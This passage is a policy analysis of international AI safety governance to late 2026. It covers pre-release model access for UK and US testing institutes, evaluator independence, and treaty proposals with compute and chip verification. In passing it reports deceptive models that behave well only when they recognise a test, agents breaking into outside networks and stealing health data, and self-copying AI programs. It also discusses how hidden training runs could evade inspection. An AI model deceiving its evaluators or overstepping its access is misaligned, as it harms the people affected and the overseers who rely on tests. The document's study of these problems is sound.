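The two reports overlap a good deal. Bengio leads both groups, and two other members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Both reports discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs, threats to human autonomy and models that recognise when they are being tested. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may receive it too late. A small ministry could reasonably ask why it should read both, and the best experts have limited time to write two reports.

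The UN Panel's report and the safety report share a leader and many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The UN Panel cites the safety report several times, including for that report's claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Some people see the overlap as useful confirmation, and participants in the discussion with Tanner and colleagues thought that views on AI risks were converging across forums, partly because of the two reports.

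The case for keeping both the safety report and the UN Panel is that they have different subjects and different supporters. The safety report is entirely about risks from AI, so it has more on whether tests can still detect dangerous capabilities. The UN Panel covers education, farming, child safety and neglected languages, which matter more to many of the governments that ranked capacity-building first. The Panel is also limited to non-military AI, which leaves gaps. It excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, while the safety report can discuss cyber operations by state-linked groups.

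The UN's claim that its Panel is the first global scientific body on AI is debatable, since the safety report already had two editions and advisers from countries as different as China, Kenya and Ukraine. But only 29 countries chose those advisers, whereas every UN member could take part in appointing the Panel. According to figures the Panel cites from the UN's trade and development body, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their governments have more reason to trust a report from a body they helped to appoint than one commissioned in London.

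Having two bodies also offers some insurance in case one fails. The safety report depends heavily on British support and on summits whose focus changes with the host, while the Panel needs donors and faces the UN review. The two seem more complementary than redundant, provided that the safety report stays narrow and the Panel relies on it for frontier risks instead of repeating the work. This seems possible, because the Panel's first proposed briefs are on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work.

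Neither body can fill gaps in the available evidence. The UN Panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that some promising methods for detecting dishonest models require access to the models' internal workings. Scientists who review published research cannot get that access on their own.

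## Access to unreleased models, 2024–2026

The British and American institutes can get more direct access to new models than scientists who review published research. They get it mostly through agreements with the companies, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt Britain's access.

### What a test before release requires

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. At a minimum, the evaluator must be able to send prompts and read the answers through the interface that customers use. But if the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator learns only that the safeguards worked that time. To find out whether the model could have carried out the attack, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which companies don't normally sell.

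Some questions about a model require white-box access, meaning access to its internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need this access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during the test and not afterwards.

Evaluators also need time, which companies are reluctant to give when a rival may launch first. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) states that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

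Institutes have to do much of their work before a model arrives. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure one of the hacking tests it used in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An institute therefore needs permanent specialists who can prepare tests for models that do not exist yet. It must also secure what it receives, because a leak could reveal a company's secrets to competitors and the model's capabilities to attackers.

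### The agreements and joint tests of 2024

The first American rules gave the government safety test results but not access to the models. In January 2024, the Biden administration began to require developers of major AI systems to report these results to the Commerce Department (Boak, 2024, *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*). The companies designed and ran the tests themselves. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry.

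In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement to give US AISI access to major new models before and after their release. UK AISI had already tested one Anthropic model before its release that June. The two institutes then began to work together, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October, and o1, which OpenAI released in December.

The institutes examined what each model could do in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tested the safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the new model with several already public. For example, if the new model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks and the best public model solved 11 (invented figures), releasing it would add little to what an attacker can already do, though the 12 tasks might be worrying in themselves. However, this comparison can miss a large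 increase in danger that builds up in small steps over several releases.

These tests were short and had limited staff, and neither institute declared a model safe. The agreements gave the institutes no power to delay a release.

President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), so companies no longer had to report their results. The voluntary agreements remained in place. In June 2025, the Commerce Department made the renamed centre, CAISI, the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported. In 2026, the centre announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

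### How much to share with the Network

The 2024 arrangement left eight of the Network's ten members outside. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide what the two institutes should pass on. Sharing can help members agree about risks, trust one another and build up their own capacity. If it does at least one of these, the institute asks two further questions:

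1. Is the information sensitive or a company's property?
2. Could it help someone build more capable models, or endanger national security, if it leaked?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. If the answer is unclear, it should decide case by case. If either answer is a definite yes, it should withhold the information from the Network, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. The table covers the first two groups.

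| Information | Benefit | Risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute, research plans | Partners grow faster and duplicate less work | Low | Share |
| Standards for evaluations | Partners get better at running and interpreting tests | Low | Share |
| Standards for estimating risks | Members can agree on how likely and serious a danger is | Low | Share |
| Testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect | Partners can contribute tests sooner | Low | Share |
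| Definitions of an AI incident | An international reporting system becomes easier to set up | Low | Share |
| Preliminary research | Less duplication, more agreement on the state of the science | It may contain methods for improving models | Case by case |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Governments can prepare | They may show criminals which models are worth stealing | Case by case |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | They may help others draw out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
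| Test results, once the model is public | Trust, and agreement on what the newest models can do | Companies may become less willing to cooperate | Case by case |

Thurnherr would withhold four kinds of information from the Network: reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, results of pre-release tests, access to unreleased models, and companies' weights, training data and technical secrets. Incident reports could alert partners that a powerful model may have been stolen, but could also reveal the weaknesses that let the thief in. The other three could end up with a company's competitors or a rival state.

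She adds that sharing takes staff time, and that partners who all adopt one institute's methods may repeat its mistakes. The Network's pilot exercise supports the second point. The members discovered Singapore's scoring error because three institutes had run the same benchmark separately.

She seems more cautious than necessary about sharing results once a model is on sale. Any institute can then buy access and run its own tests, so withholding a general score protects very little. The case for withholding detailed methods is better, since criminals could also use an effective way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

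Most of the scheme follows from the need to keep companies cooperative. Thurnherr acknowledges that their cooperation would matter less if the institutes could compel them to share information, and that Britain and the United States might lose their advantage over other members. Britain nearly lost its advantage in 2026.

### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. A model must complete a long series of attack steps without human help. In 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the model could exploit poorly protected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute expected more models to have this ability and advised organisations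 to install updates promptly and control who has access to their systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that such gains were not limited to one family of models. An institute that tests several companies' models can show this more credibly than any one of those companies could.

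The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company with sensitive research and took five months to prepare. On 1 December 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both completed the range. The institute wrote that the range was solved the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours.

So UK AISI could show that the models had a serious ability, but not how far it extended. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and said both models had done original security research on their own, something it had not seen before.

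The ranges also make attacks easier in some respects because, as the AI Security Institute notes, they lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no human defenders either, and the institute tested the models without their usual safeguards. The result is therefore good evidence of what Astra can do on a network that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence of what it can do against a well-defended bank or what a customer can get from the public version.

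UK AISI nevertheless had what it needed to evaluate these models, including skilled staff and access to the models without safeguards. Its main difficulty was making tests hard enough. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The money should help it build tests faster, but cannot give it access to models that companies withhold.

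### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. UK AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra just before releasing it.

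The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the matter in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his statement that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. That meant Anthropic had not singled out his institute, but also that the institute's years of work with the company had earned it no special treatment.

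On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

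That aim is reasonable, because if a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, those agencies will want to repair them before more people have the model. But if a company allows three weeks for testing before a launch and the American review takes all three, Britain can start only once the model is public, too late for its findings to influence the release. In 2024 the two institutes avoided this by testing at the same time.

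The request may also explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. The company said it was working with the American government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad. The government had already restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

The White House soon reversed course. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, also covered the decision. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced it in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

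Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That seems right, since Britain lost access through an informal request and regained it through lobbying. Both governments belong to the Network, but membership gave Britain no rule to invoke. A smaller member with the same complaint would probably have found it harder to get officials in Washington to listen.

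### The American centre loses its director and its voice

Meanwhile, the American government had weakened its own testing centre. In April 2026, days after CAISI's new director took the job, the White House asked him to resign. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with that company was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor left after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

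White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing, which gave security officials more influence. CAISI continued to test models for the government, and OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, worried that too much testing by any agency would slow companies down.

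The halt lasted beyond the summer. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By October, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA adds that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

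Supporters of the change think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Critics fear that officials will change or hide findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also expects a focus on national security to crowd out privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

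There are good reasons, reflected in Thurnherr's scheme, to keep some test results secret, but they do not justify a complete halt to publication. UK AISI has published general conclusions about Mythos Preview and Astra without giving instructions to attackers, and CAISI could have done the same. If CAISI publishes nothing, Congress cannot judge whether a test was any good, and the other members of the Network cannot learn much from it.

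Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a private partner. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI, with 600 questions about knowledge that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. These results are useful, but they do not replace the government's own assessments of named models before release.

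### The European Union's power to demand access

The EU relies less on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the office suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through the normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

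This is a much stronger position than UK AISI's, but the law mainly covers models on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The AI Office therefore probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may give UK AISI a model weeks before the AI Office has any right to see it.

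The EU's code of practice covers testing before release. Developers who sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term. A developer could argue that a few days with the customer interface is appropriate, while an evaluator might want two months with the model's weights. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, evaluators can use the duty to bargain for access but can do little else with it.

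Even if the AI Office forced a company to hand over a model, it would still have to know which abilities to look for and how to draw them out. UK AISI has more experience of that. Europe's legal powers and Britain's expertise would be more useful together, if companies did not object to the sharing.

### Access and independence

Companies have recently offered some private evaluators more access than institutes usually get. After several incidents in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

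AI companies still choose their evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the two sides. In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depended on their findings. They also wanted AI companies not to own or govern evaluators, and each company to use several who would be free to disagree in public.

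Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies technology and society, thinks such rules do not address the main problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share donors and staff with each other and with the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's detailed standard, whose gaps include an employment check that misses recent jobs at the company and pending job offers. The standard also cannot deal with future access, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company even if nobody mentions it.

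Shared donors and former employers do not prove that any evaluator has hidden a result, and most people who can test frontier models have worked somewhere in this small field. But the argument about future access is strong, and it applies to government institutes too. UK AISI is publicly funded and evidently willing to publish awkward findings, since it reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to test the company's next model.

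A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much independence matters. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous ability, and evaluators never report the ability when it is absent. An evaluator with good access finds it in 80% of the models that have it. The table gives the chance that a model has the ability even though the evaluator has not reported it.

| Evaluator | Dangerous models it reports | Chance of danger after a clean report |
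|---|---|---|
| Good access, publishes everything | 80% | 5% |
| Good access, hides half of what it finds | 40% | 13% |
| Poor access, publishes everything | 20% | 17% |

The second evaluator's clean report lowers the chance of danger from 20% before any test to 13%, which is much weaker evidence than the first evaluator provides. With these numbers, a clean report from the honest evaluator with poor access is the weakest evidence of the three. So the view that access without independence proves little is about right for reassuring results, though independence without access can prove even less. A report of danger from any of the three is worth taking seriously, especially if the evaluator had something to lose by making it.

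Even the first evaluator's 80% may be optimistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the setting of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company could cite a clean report as proof of safety even if the evaluator had only a few days and used the wrong tests.

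Governments could reduce the leverage companies have from controlling future access by making access a legal right, as the EU has partly done. Britain could pass a similar law for models sold in Britain. It would still have no right of access to a model that an American company offered only in the United States, unless the American government agreed to grant one.

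## Renewed proposals for binding agreements, 2025–2026

An international agreement that included the United States could give Britain the access that British law cannot. Governments have mostly avoided binding agreements on AI, but they have negotiated one treaty.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, but China did not. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign when the convention opened in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

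Each party must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, for example, someone must assess the system's risks before and during its use. A rejected applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Governments must also consider whether to suspend or ban some uses of AI.

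The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development are also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.

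These exceptions leave much of what the institutes worry about outside the convention. It would probably not cover a model with dangerous hacking abilities that a company had trained but not yet released. The parties report to one another on what they have done, and each needs an independent oversight body at home, but there are no international inspectors and no penalties.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not entered into force by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it under an administration whose delegate in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether.

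### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Some researchers want a treaty that limits the development of AI itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

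They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably follow human intentions, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. One country could not stop the race alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The draft therefore starts with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and press other states to join.

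#### Limits on training

The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

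Scher and colleagues would forbid training above about 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could legally train its equal in the same way. People could still use existing models. In 2023, Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to get a licence above about the same threshold.

#### Registering chips

A limit on training is useless if companies can train in secret, so the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Owners would report their chips, and governments would look for unreported ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

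An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need two years at full speed to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, or four years at half speed, which is more realistic. Few people would attempt an illegal training run that takes so long. But at half speed the same 16 chips would pass 10²², the lower threshold for seeking approval, in about 15 days. The cap on chips therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the approval requirement.

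Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year. After four years, the same capability would take about 1/81 of the operations, and 16 unmonitored chips could match the four-year run in about 18 days. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative.

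#### Inspections and breaches

An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the coalition. A technical body would do most of the monitoring, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips in declared data centres. If a party suspected a secret site, the Council could approve a challenge inspection.

The Council makes such decisions by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates for this possible veto by protecting each country's right to monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence methods.

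Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. After a dispute procedure, the other parties could respond with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which seems to allow sabotage or force. They could take the same measures against a country that never joined the agreement.

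These penalties would be severe for a small state, but much less credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because an attack on either one's data centres could start a war. In practice, each would probably rely on the other to comply for fear that a breach would restart the race.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that racing ahead would concentrate far more power, possibly in the hands of fewer than ten people.

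The draft also leaves the chips intact, so a country that left the coalition could start a large training run fairly quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay such a run by a decade or more, but would cost much more and end many harmless uses.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information. But waiting makes their plan harder to carry out. The plan limits the training of models but lets people run existing ones, so it would no longer be enough if an existing model could do most of the work of AI research.

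### What inspectors could check

The draft depends on verification methods at very different stages of development. The table follows Scher and colleagues' account of what is practical.

| | What can be checked now | What cannot yet be checked reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of the few factories that make advanced chips; location of declared chips | Chips sold earlier and then hidden; what a chip is doing, if its owner can tamper with it |
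| Data centres | Large sites, from their electricity use and from satellite images; equipment, by visiting | What the computers are working on, without physical access |
| Staff | Who has the relevant skills, perhaps tens of thousands of people at most; what they tell interviewers | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Researchers hope that chips will eventually report their own activity, for instance through remote attestation, in which a chip sends a cryptographically signed message about the software it is running. Scher and colleagues consider this technology early-stage and expect owners to evade it if inspectors do not know where the chips are, for example by not installing the necessary update.

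Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes another method. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. The developer would keep its training data and settings so that inspectors could repeat a small part of the training and check whether the fingerprint matched. A mismatch could reveal that the developer had declared a small, harmless run but carried out a different one.

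Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a share *f* of the chips in a data centre take part in a hidden run, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one chip involved in the run is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if the owner of a centre with 10,000 chips diverted 200 of them (2%), checking 150 chips would give inspectors about a 95% chance of exposing the run.

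That is the chance of detection, *p*, for a breach inside a declared data centre whose chips keep honest records. The inspection has no chance of detecting a breach that uses undeclared chips, so *p* then depends on spies and whistleblowers. Verification research has made more progress on detecting breaches in declared data centres than on detecting those that use undeclared chips.

Inspectors also have to distinguish training a model from running it for customers, since the draft allows much more of the latter. This is becoming harder because, in a common training method, a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones, so most of the computation resembles ordinary use.

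Interviews with staff may be the hardest part to enforce fairly. Monitoring data centres would not reveal that a researcher had explained a new algorithm at dinner, and governments could use the interviews and surveillance meant to detect such conversations against people they dislike. Whistleblowers are a less intrusive source of information, but probably a weak one in countries where speaking out is dangerous.

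### Companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a way to slow AI development. It proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay's second part, published in November, set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

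Some of the pressure came from former AI company staff such as Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic. He told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe and possibly involving AI programs that copy themselves.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* objected that the executives calling for a pause were also rushing to build more powerful systems. But a company, like a state in a race with another state, can honestly prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down alone. The better criticism is that the companies have promised to admit evaluators, which each can do by itself, but have not agreed to limit their pace. Such a deal between competitors might break competition law, so they would probably need a government's help.

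The United States and China, the two governments best placed to help, have agreed to talk. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

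The incident channel could be useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, officials in Washington could quickly explain that it was not a deliberate attack. But the announcement did not limit what either country may build or give either a way to check what the other is doing. It is weaker cooperation than even the summit declarations, though it involves the two countries whose restraint would matter most.

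### The middle powers and the scientists

Other governments went further in a joint statement on controlling frontier AI, which Norway and Finland led during the UN General Assembly in September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts 20 countries and the EU among the statement's supporters, including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked for common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

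Australia supported the statement. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the General Assembly that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the website of the country's public health insurance system and stolen health data, according to a Politico report that the Armenian site mitk.am (2026) translated. Neither the United States nor Britain joined the statement. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, feared that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordinating role if they could.

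On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request. CNA reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containment, meaning the measures that keep a model from reaching outside systems during development and testing. The body would also keep a register of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public.

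The scientists wanted developers to start immediately, without waiting for the new body. They said advanced models should at first have no connection to outside networks and should be under independent oversight. The signatories considered voluntary commitments insufficient. In September, six companies had signed an accord at the White House that had no formal means of enforcement.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of a threat to humanity's existence.

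LeCun may be right about the cause, but engineering failures are a good reason to have engineering standards. Aviation authorities can investigate crashes without believing that aircraft threaten humanity. Virkkunen's objection works for models on the European market but is weaker for the incidents that prompted the letter, because several happened during tests, when the Act may not yet cover a model.

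The proposed body would be a modest agency, because it would not have to find every chip in the world or set limits on how capable models may become. An incident register would mostly require companies to share what they already learn from their own investigations. A containment standard would require more, because inspectors would have to enter laboratories to check that models were cut off from the internet. Governments would need to give the body that right by treaty or use their own inspectors under national law.

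### The Manchester Compact

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

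Burnham based his warning on a letter from UK AISI. The institute stressed its uncertainty but thought that, if development continued on its current course, AI might improve faster than people learned to supervise and control it. Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the institute thought that AI was now much closer to improving itself without human involvement than it had been a few months earlier. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

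The compact would rest on four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for instance in science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

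The second and third principles are the easiest to turn into duties. A government could set a deadline for reporting incidents and say which documents an independent expert may see. The first describes an outcome that, according to UK AISI, nobody knows how to guarantee for much stronger systems. A country could sign it in good faith and still have no way to test whether its companies complied. The principles also contain no threshold and no condition for stopping, although 20 companies promised both after Seoul.

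#### The missing standards

More concrete rules may follow. Burnham's office promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had already described the practices it considered most urgent. The institute noted that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", only to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards.

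The promised standards do not seem to have appeared by 4 December. The day before, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still saying that Britain would develop them with India and other countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. Burnham planned to outline his ideas to the other leaders in Miami later that month.

#### The precedent of 2008

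ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that Burnham compared his plan with the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. By his account, small working groups agreed principles that each country then applied. The compact will therefore probably be soft law. The G20 founded the Financial Stability Board in 2009 without a treaty, and the board's members agreed to follow common standards and let other members review their progress. Banking supervisors could then impose many of the standards in their own countries.

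AI lacks most of those supervisors. Britain itself could not yet impose the third principle on an uncooperative developer. On 18 November, a committee of MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to require model access, independent verification and incident reporting, or to stop a dangerous system. The government has said it will consider legislation on reporting serious incidents. If it also passed laws on access and verification, other countries could use them as a model.

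Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until November 2027 and wanted international work to start at once. Meanwhile, companies were agreeing on their own principles. On 4 December, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The principles hold that developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

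The table places the main proposals among the three models.

| Proposal | Model | What would bind | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Duties to protect rights, mainly in public uses of AI | The parties, from one another's reports |
| MIRI draft | Treaty with an agency | Limits on training, chips and research | A technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence |
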